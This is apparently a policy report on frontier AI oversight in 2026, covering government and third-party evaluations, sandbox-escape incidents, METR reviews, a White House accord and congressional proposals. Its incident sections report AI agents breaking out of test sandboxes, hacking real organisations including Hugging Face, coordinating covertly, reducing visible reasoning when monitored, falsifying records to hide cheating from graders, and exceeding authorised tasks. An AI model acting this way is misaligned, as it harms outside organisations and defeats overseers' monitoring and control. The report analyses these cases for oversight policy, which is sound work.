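OpenAI had already published some of this about its own model. Financial Express reports that GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to change its reasoning in 60.9% of cases when that reasoning was fairly short, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also disclosed that the model sometimes reduced its visible reasoning when it had information that someone was monitoring it. Officials could have learned from this about a problem at one company, but AISI's own tests on models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave them evidence of a wider trend. A company would normally struggle to make that comparison, because rivals do not give it their unreleased models.

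The trend also affects laws that rely on developers' records. For example, the European Commission can ask for a model's logs after an incident, but the logs will be less useful if the model did much of its planning without writing it down.

### How Mythos Preview led to a voluntary review

AISI's tests of Mythos Preview in April supported Anthropic's decision to restrict the model. A commentator in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* cited the institute's estimate that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks was doubling every four months, twice the pace it had recorded a few months earlier.

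In May the White House considered an order that would have given the government 90 days to examine a new model before its release. President Trump withdrew it amid concerns that it could make American AI companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Its voluntary framework cut the period to at most 30 days, Tom's Hardware reported. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, which The Next Web calls a direct response to the Mythos crisis.

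The order assigned the design of the reviews to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA. They only have to consult NIST, even though its centre had already carried out more than 40 evaluations. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finished the framework in August but kept even the measures and the starting date secret.

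Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train models on published test questions. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with CAISI, makes this argument in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. But the government could keep its questions secret and still publish its procedures and the names of the models it has reviewed.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standard. These centres already do classified work and do not depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. However, adding another set of assessors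 would take time, and the review lasts only 30 days.

The Congressional Research Service says companies that take part may face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and test results. Officials could learn something about a model's planning horizon from answers about its training, but would not from the order's test of hacking ability. The Service also warns that attackers could target the federal systems that hold such details.

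### Cooperation or compulsion

Voluntary agreements have given governments access that legal powers have not. By early December 2026 the European Commission, which can compel a developer to provide its model, had not announced any tests. Its power over models not on the European market is also disputed. CAISI, which cannot compel anyone, had tested several unreleased models by May. OpenAI presents its agreements as a way to find and fix problems quickly, and the work on ChatGPT Agent supports this. A company has reason to explain how its product works to testers it expects to help it, but to have lawyers review every answer it gives a regulator it expects to fine it.

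Cooperation lasts only as long as both sides want it, and a dispute over OpenAI's models shows how a company can narrow access without ending it. In one simulation, AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's work. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it was given only the actions, and 51% when it was also given the full reasoning, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The reasoning may have made harmful actions look justified. AISI also warned that models from the same family may have the same blind spots.

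OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which ruled out the obvious remedy of using another company's model as the monitor. OpenAI may have wanted to keep the reasoning from competitors, which is a legitimate concern. AISI said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A regulator with a legal right to the reasoning could have offered to protect it in some other way and run the test it wanted.

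Access can also shrink when a government's priorities change. The Trump administration renegotiated the first two American agreements to match its own priorities, and CAISI stressed national security and international competition when it announced the new ones. A later administration could ask for more attention to loss of control, or drop the agreements altogether. The agreements also cover only the companies that choose to sign. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed 21 months after Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither announcement included Meta.

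Legal powers would not remove every weakness of government testing. A model that detects a test may behave differently whether or not its developer volunteered it for testing. AISI has found some form of cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, and during one of them agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since made its test environment more secure. A government with a legal right to test models would need the same precautions and staff as skilled as AISI's.

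Governments can combine the two approaches. The European Commission starts with informal talks and reserves its powers for when they fail. A similar British or American law could leave most testing to agreement and apply only when a company refused access or set conditions that spoiled a test. Some companies might then share less than they do now, but voluntary testing does not guarantee full access either. OpenAI limited AISI's access when it had no legal duty to provide any.

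## The 2026 incidents in which models reached outside systems

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had broken into the computers of real organisations. The tests measured how well the models could hack, and the models lacked some of the safeguards in customers' versions. Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies' own statements, which leave out several important dates.

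### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, in sandboxes without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release caused most of the trouble, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers, played a smaller part. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet through flaws in an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. They broke into Hugging Face using login details they had found online and previously unknown flaws in its software.

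OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately, but they left one another messages in the internal service, shared their discoveries and divided up the work. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found this message board and 700 joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's network.

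According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training had reached the internet by 26 May, and a team at the company saw some of this at about that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test that was using the internal service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the service. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

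On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services during the attack. They used one account to relay their traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two. The company did not name the services or say when it told their owners.

### Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's first statement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. In each test, Claude had to find hidden information in a simulated network and was told it had no internet access, but the computers were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for developers.

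In four of the runs, the fictional target's name matched a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and one of them gave the model a way into a security company. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

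Meta's case came out through the press. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta confirmed on the same day, 5 August, that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service after Irregular accidentally gave the model internet access. Irregular said this was the same fault in its test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed.

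On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it also had a case at Irregular and another at Britain's AISI. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access for a test that began on 25 July. It noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, contained the activity within about an hour, and told OpenAI on 3 August. It identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's limits, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI, a government body, found out before the developer because it was running the test.

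### Who knew, and when

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 8 to 13 July | Earliest in April, exact dates not public | Not public |
| When the developer noticed | 19 July, and linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July | 23 to 24 July | Not public |
| When the victim knew | Hugging Face noticed in the week of 13 July, exact day not in its announcement | Anthropic reached two on 27 July and was still trying to reach the third on 30 July | Not public |
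| When an authority knew | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July. OpenAI also contacted authorities, dates not public | EU officials by August, exact date not public | Not public |
| When the public knew | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 30 July from Anthropic | 5 August from the press, then Meta |

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed an intrusion. Anthropic started looking for cases because OpenAI had gone public, and within a day it found some going back to April. A confidential report to a government would have prompted this search only if officials had passed the warning on to other developers.

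OpenAI was less forthcoming about another episode. In the spring its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Outside researchers discovered this in late August, and Reuters published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day, though its leaders had known for weeks. The company explained that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to the Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

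### Did any law require a report?

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under California's law, according to Mission Local. There is no sign that the hack injured anyone or caused catastrophic damage.

The law's remaining provision concerns models that deceive their developers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out deception, and ExploitGym measures hacking. OpenAI's technical report, published 16 days after the hearing, describes models that tried to erase or falsify their records to hide their cheating from an automated grader. None of these attempts changed the logs that OpenAI's graders and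 monitors relied on, and the company found little evidence of attempts to fool people. The state could reasonably decide that this evidence did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but Snow gave the state's answer before OpenAI had published it.

If the law had applied, its 15-day deadline would have depended on when OpenAI "discovered" the incident. OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report if the count began on 20 July, but only until 10 June, a month before the attack, if it began on 26 May, when agents first got online. The Anthropic cases fit the law's definition less well, since Anthropic reported no injuries and no deliberate attempts to escape. Too little is public about Meta's case to judge whether it fits.

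The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents was already in force in Europe, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duty applies to models on the market, and that OpenAI had never released the main model in the Hugging Face attack. That defence is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was commercially available. One of its agents copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The Code of Practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If that period began when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, it ended on 25 July.

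OpenAI and Anthropic informed EU officials about their incidents, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). OpenAI also filed a report on the German wiki, but the Commission would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported promptly. The wiki incident caused no measurable harm, so the Code set no obvious deadline for reporting it.

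No US federal law on frontier AI required a report. On 7 August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta to ask, among other things, whether it had told any federal agency and when it had first noticed the problem.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn and sued it on 16 November under older laws, for public nuisance and unfair competition. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested this claim, and the larger figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. If the claim is accurate, the public had heard about roughly a third of the incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the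 Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

In September OpenAI adopted voluntary rules for publishing cases in which its models misbehave. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, which would probably include another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, have no deadline. OpenAI disclosed the next escape faster. On 20 September an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, and the company announced this five days later. Its monitors had raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1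 Astra release over safety concerns*.

### Persistent agents or faulty tests

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's values. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, so real companies looked like part of the exercise. If so, the remedy is to seal tests properly and monitor them as they run. Some of OpenAI's evidence supports this view. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its commercial product, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. OpenAI also found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

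Faulty tests better explain how the agents got out than why they kept going. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent reasoned, the more likely it was to join in. Most agents already had the hidden answer but believed the grader would also check how they had found it, so some kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's grader made no such check. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might help the group later. Scientists who worry about long planning horizons had predicted this kind of behaviour.

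Mythos 5 showed similar persistence. To publish its program it needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. The model tried several ways to get money for a phone number before it found a free email provider. It had reasoned early on that publishing the program on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the target was real, but did not stop for that reason. Only Anthropic's newest model stopped because the target was real. Anthropic hopes that more advanced models will behave better, but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled experiment.

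The OpenAI agents also behaved differently from one another. Some read the message board, decided that the hacking was wrong and left. Another hesitated to attack a real company but went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

Each explanation suggests a different rule. Standards for sandboxes would probably have prevented the Anthropic and Meta cases, where the models already had an open way out. They would have worked less reliably against OpenAI's agents, which broke out of a sandbox that the company had tested. To reduce that risk, a regulator would also have to ask what behavior developers reward in training. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some earlier cheating, including that of an agent that stole a program it was supposed to recreate. The company is now training models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

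Osogami's cap, which counts connected actions together, would have been hard to apply. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, but OpenAI's incident leaders did not know about the message board that connected them.

The models were trying to pass a test, and neither company found that its models had a secret goal of their own. This is less alarming than a plan to escape human control, but the argument for banning long-term planning agents never depended on the agents having sinister goals.

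### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it went beyond its task without asking.

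The model was also less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Customers want an agent that keeps trying, but the Hugging Face attack came largely from agents that would not give up on impossible tasks. Jain described the decision as a trade-off.

The public learned the reasons from press reports of Jain's statements. California's law did not require OpenAI to publish a risk summary for a model it shelved. The press reports include neither test scores nor the standard OpenAI applied, so a regulator could not use them to hold another company to that standard. Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which leaves unclear what standard a model must meet before the company's own staff can use it.

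## Outside evaluators and the White House accord

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, only people inside the company could compare the model's test results with the standard it had missed. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside both the developer and the government that tests models or reviews safety claims. It can make that comparison if the developer gives it access. Several developers gave evaluators access in 2026, and in September six companies promised in an accord with President Trump to work with outside auditors or evaluators, which no American law yet required.

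### METR's review of a claim of low risk

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the catastrophic risks of its models, covering the period up to 15 July. It gave a rating of low to the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. In February it had rated the same risk very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The August rating covered Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release.

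Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Another is that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour. Anthropic also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned only in certain situations, but thinks they are just "somewhat likely" to do so if hidden misalignment affected everything the model does.

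METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on 20 October. It is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it but cut nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

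Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

A risk that is low because models are weak will rise as developers make them stronger. In the earlier calculation about seizing control, an agent that expects to fail obeys at every step, regardless of what it would do if its odds were better. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of limitations that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The rating was also more than three months out of date by the time METR's review appeared.

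Anthropic admits in its public report that its monitoring does not cover all the work its agents do and that there are simple ways to disable it. The report sensibly omits the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and the data that trains future models. Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version, and the examples withheld from the public one led them to conclude that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who read only the public report would therefore have overestimated this safeguard.

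Reviews can also lead a company to correct its own account. METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. The update anticipated revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

### Working inside a developer

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to work this way. The company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

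CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. The company generally tries to share details of a model's architecture, after internal approval, when a risk assessment requires them.

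OpenAI tried a smaller arrangement from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, someone accompanied both researchers on site, and the devices OpenAI issued to them never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary.

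| | METR's review of 20 October | METR's team inside Anthropic | Pilot inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Three reviewers | Six | Two |
| What they could see | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal systems, much as the company's own risk assessors do | Internal code, documents and some technical staff |
| Company's control over publication | Could veto the review or cut any part | No veto over findings, but can require narrowly defined cuts | Could cut sensitive information from the summary |
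| Could the evaluators reveal cuts? | METR disclosed that there were none | Yes, and they can dispute them in public | Not on their own |

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at this level while it reviews the part of the August report on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to cuts they may challenge.

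An outside evaluator can also prompt a company to search its own records more thoroughly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search behind the company's July disclosure of three break-ins missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no other case as serious. No report to a government had revealed the January incident.

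### What evaluators may publish or tell a government

METR had deep access to Anthropic but could not fully share the evidence it gathered there. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration.

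METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set. A regulator would want to examine the evidence on whether the models had crossed it, because Anthropic both wrote the threshold and decides when a model has reached it.

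METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers. In a statement about the cuts, which appears in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. METR did list which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know which important evidence is missing.

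Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for the regulator, so it can learn what they learn, whereas METR's team works for a non-profit. Press accounts of METR's agreement with Anthropic describe what METR may publish, but mention no separate right to show officials the evidence that Anthropic cuts.

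Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) expects embedded evaluators to report incidents, but notes that no standards yet exist for reporting their findings. An evaluator who reported a serious finding to the authorities against the company's wishes would face some legal risk. California's new whistleblower protection probably would not help, because it covers certain employees of frontier developers and the evaluator works for another organisation. A contract could solve this by naming an agency to which evaluators may report everything. The agency would then need to protect the trade secrets it received.

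Publication rights were in dispute until shortly before Anthropic's announcement. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

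Companies can influence an outside report even if they cannot veto it. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood planned a two-day investigation at OpenAI. It grew to six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They later edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced some decisions about what to write and cut. That concern would not arise if developers had to let investigators in.

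### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies and governments respond to outside evaluations. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

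Most of these findings did not call for a response. The team classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 of those met the study's criteria for significant risk. The team checked whether the company had publicly described a specific and proportionate remedy, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had credited the finding. It found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%).

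A company that quietly fixed a problem would count among the 86%, as would one that announced a fix without crediting the evaluator. The share of findings that companies ignored is therefore probably lower. OpenAI, for example, repaired the flaws that American government testers found in ChatGPT Agent and publicly explained how the testers had found them.

But a government that relies on public documents has the same limitation as the study, because it can't tell an unannounced fix from no fix. Even the evaluators may not know whether a weakness has been fixed. In the pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood discovered a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

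Governments also rarely responded. The study found some use of the evidence in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that companies would respond more consistently if formal procedures existed for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and checking the fix. Under such a procedure, OpenAI might have to answer METR by a deadline and then let it try the same attack again.

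### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits".

Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also make sure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditors.

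The promise about unintended access followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments. The accord's controls apply during training, earlier than a review just before release. The accord does not mention long-term planning. An auditor could report that a company's monitoring works as designed without asking what behaviour the company rewards in training or how far ahead its agents plan.

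None of the four layers includes a report to the government. The auditors' findings go to the company's own board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices.

The accord also sets no penalty for a company that fails to comply. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this with the order Trump signed in June, which set up voluntary government scrutiny of models before release. The accord leaves open whether "it may make sense to codify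 these steps into laws or regulations".

State law might make some of the promises enforceable. If a company wrote its commitments under the accord into its published safety framework and then ignored them, California's attorney general could seek a penalty. A company could avoid this by leaving the commitments out of the framework.

On 3 December officials met representatives of the companies, including SpaceX for its AI division, and set the first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the details.

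| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

On this schedule, a company can hire its auditor a month before it settles the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. The board committee may also meet before the auditor can finish an assessment, so the first reviews will probably show whether each company has set up its system but not how well it works. The government will be able to see whether a company has missed a date, but to learn whether the controls would stop an agent from leaving its sandbox, it would have to ask the company for the auditor's report or run its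 own tests.

Still, the accord led companies with very different records to accept the principle of outside checks. Meta, which had declined to sign the European Union's Code of Practice, has promised under the accord to hire an external auditor, though it can choose which one.

### Paying and choosing the auditors

An evaluator that depends on a company for money or access has a reason not to displease it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Anthropic itself says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

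Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to judge by this standard. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's fees. But it makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a finding that slowed AI adoption could hurt that part of its business.

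*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. With pooled funding, developers might pay into a common fund and an independent body could choose who evaluates each of them. An evaluator would then not lose its income for criticising one company. The fund would still depend on the industry, so the companies could press for a smaller budget or narrower tests unless a law fixed their contributions.

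Funding would not guarantee access, because a company could still turn away a well-paid evaluator it disliked. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have called in a public letter for broad access to AI companies, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. METR has also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, who may speak more openly when no manager is in the room.

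Licensing would give auditors a reason to reject weak controls if a public body could withdraw their licences for careless work. Dean Ball's proposal for private regulators relies on this threat. Illinois's ban on financial ties between auditors and developers addresses independence more directly, but it doesn't start until 2028, and developers will still pay their auditors.

Strict rules on independence could worsen the shortage of qualified people. Six companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, and those auditors must be able to tell, for example, when a model is only pretending to share its developer's aims. Companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would leave even fewer experts available to each company.

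Confining evaluators to one company would also make comparisons between developers harder. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a single pilot study of the risks from agents that they use internally. Evaluators confined to one company could not run such a study, and rival developers have little reason to share the evidence themselves. METR's arrangement at Anthropic protects secrets with a less restrictive rule. The embedded team does not share what it learns with other METR staff, even those who work with Anthropic on separate projects.

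New evaluators can add people to the field, but Anthropic reserves the right to approve their reports while they learn how its models work. An inexperienced auditor may therefore start with the least access and the least freedom to publish. Amodei has proposed requiring frontier developers to have embedded evaluators. This would stop a company from shutting out all evaluators, but a company that could still choose its evaluators could replace a critical one with a more lenient one.

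## Two 2026 proposals to Congress, one to slow development and one to ban superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for federal legislation with five elements, including embedded evaluators. Two months earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI. Both proposals would let the federal government stop a model, which California's law does not allow, and both cover developers' work before release. Amodei wants development to continue more slowly while safety work catches up, whereas Sanders and Casar want the most advanced work to stop until a new federal department has written rules for it.

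By then many people at the AI companies also wanted to slow development. On 28 July more than 1,100 of their employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

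### What Amodei would require

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offers "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" but no statutory text. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes the outline's requirements. Developers would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it seemed unsafe. Evaluators would work inside each company. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. They would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models.

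An assessment before training would come earlier than anything California receives. Nobody can measure the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, so the assessment would have to be based on the company's plans, such as how much computation it will use and what behaviour it will reward. These facts would give a regulator interested in long-horizon planning the information it wants, if the law required companies to include them.

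The blogger thezvi supports independent audits of risk assessments but doubts that a law could stop a determined company from gaming them. Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a separate safety policy, which thezvi takes as evidence that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real".

Amodei's outline builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework covered models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations if the developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a rich start-up without sales, which California's law might miss. The framework also named AI-accelerated AI development as one of four catastrophic risks, alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and loss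 of control.

Amodei would let states go further than the federal law in most areas. Companies that complied with the law would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. Dean Ball's scheme of private regulators, by contrast, offers developers protection from some lawsuits in return for joining.

### How much a 60 to 90 day wait would slow things down

The wait is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, and its effect depends on how much the new model would speed up research. Suppose a developer's staff need $W$ days to build the next model with the help of their current one, and a new model would make them $s$ times as fast. If they can use it at once, they finish in $W/s$ days. If they have to wait $w$ days, they carry on with the current model in the meantime and then do the remaining work at the higher speed. The wait therefore delays them by

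$$w + \frac{W-w}{s} - \frac{W}{s} = w\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

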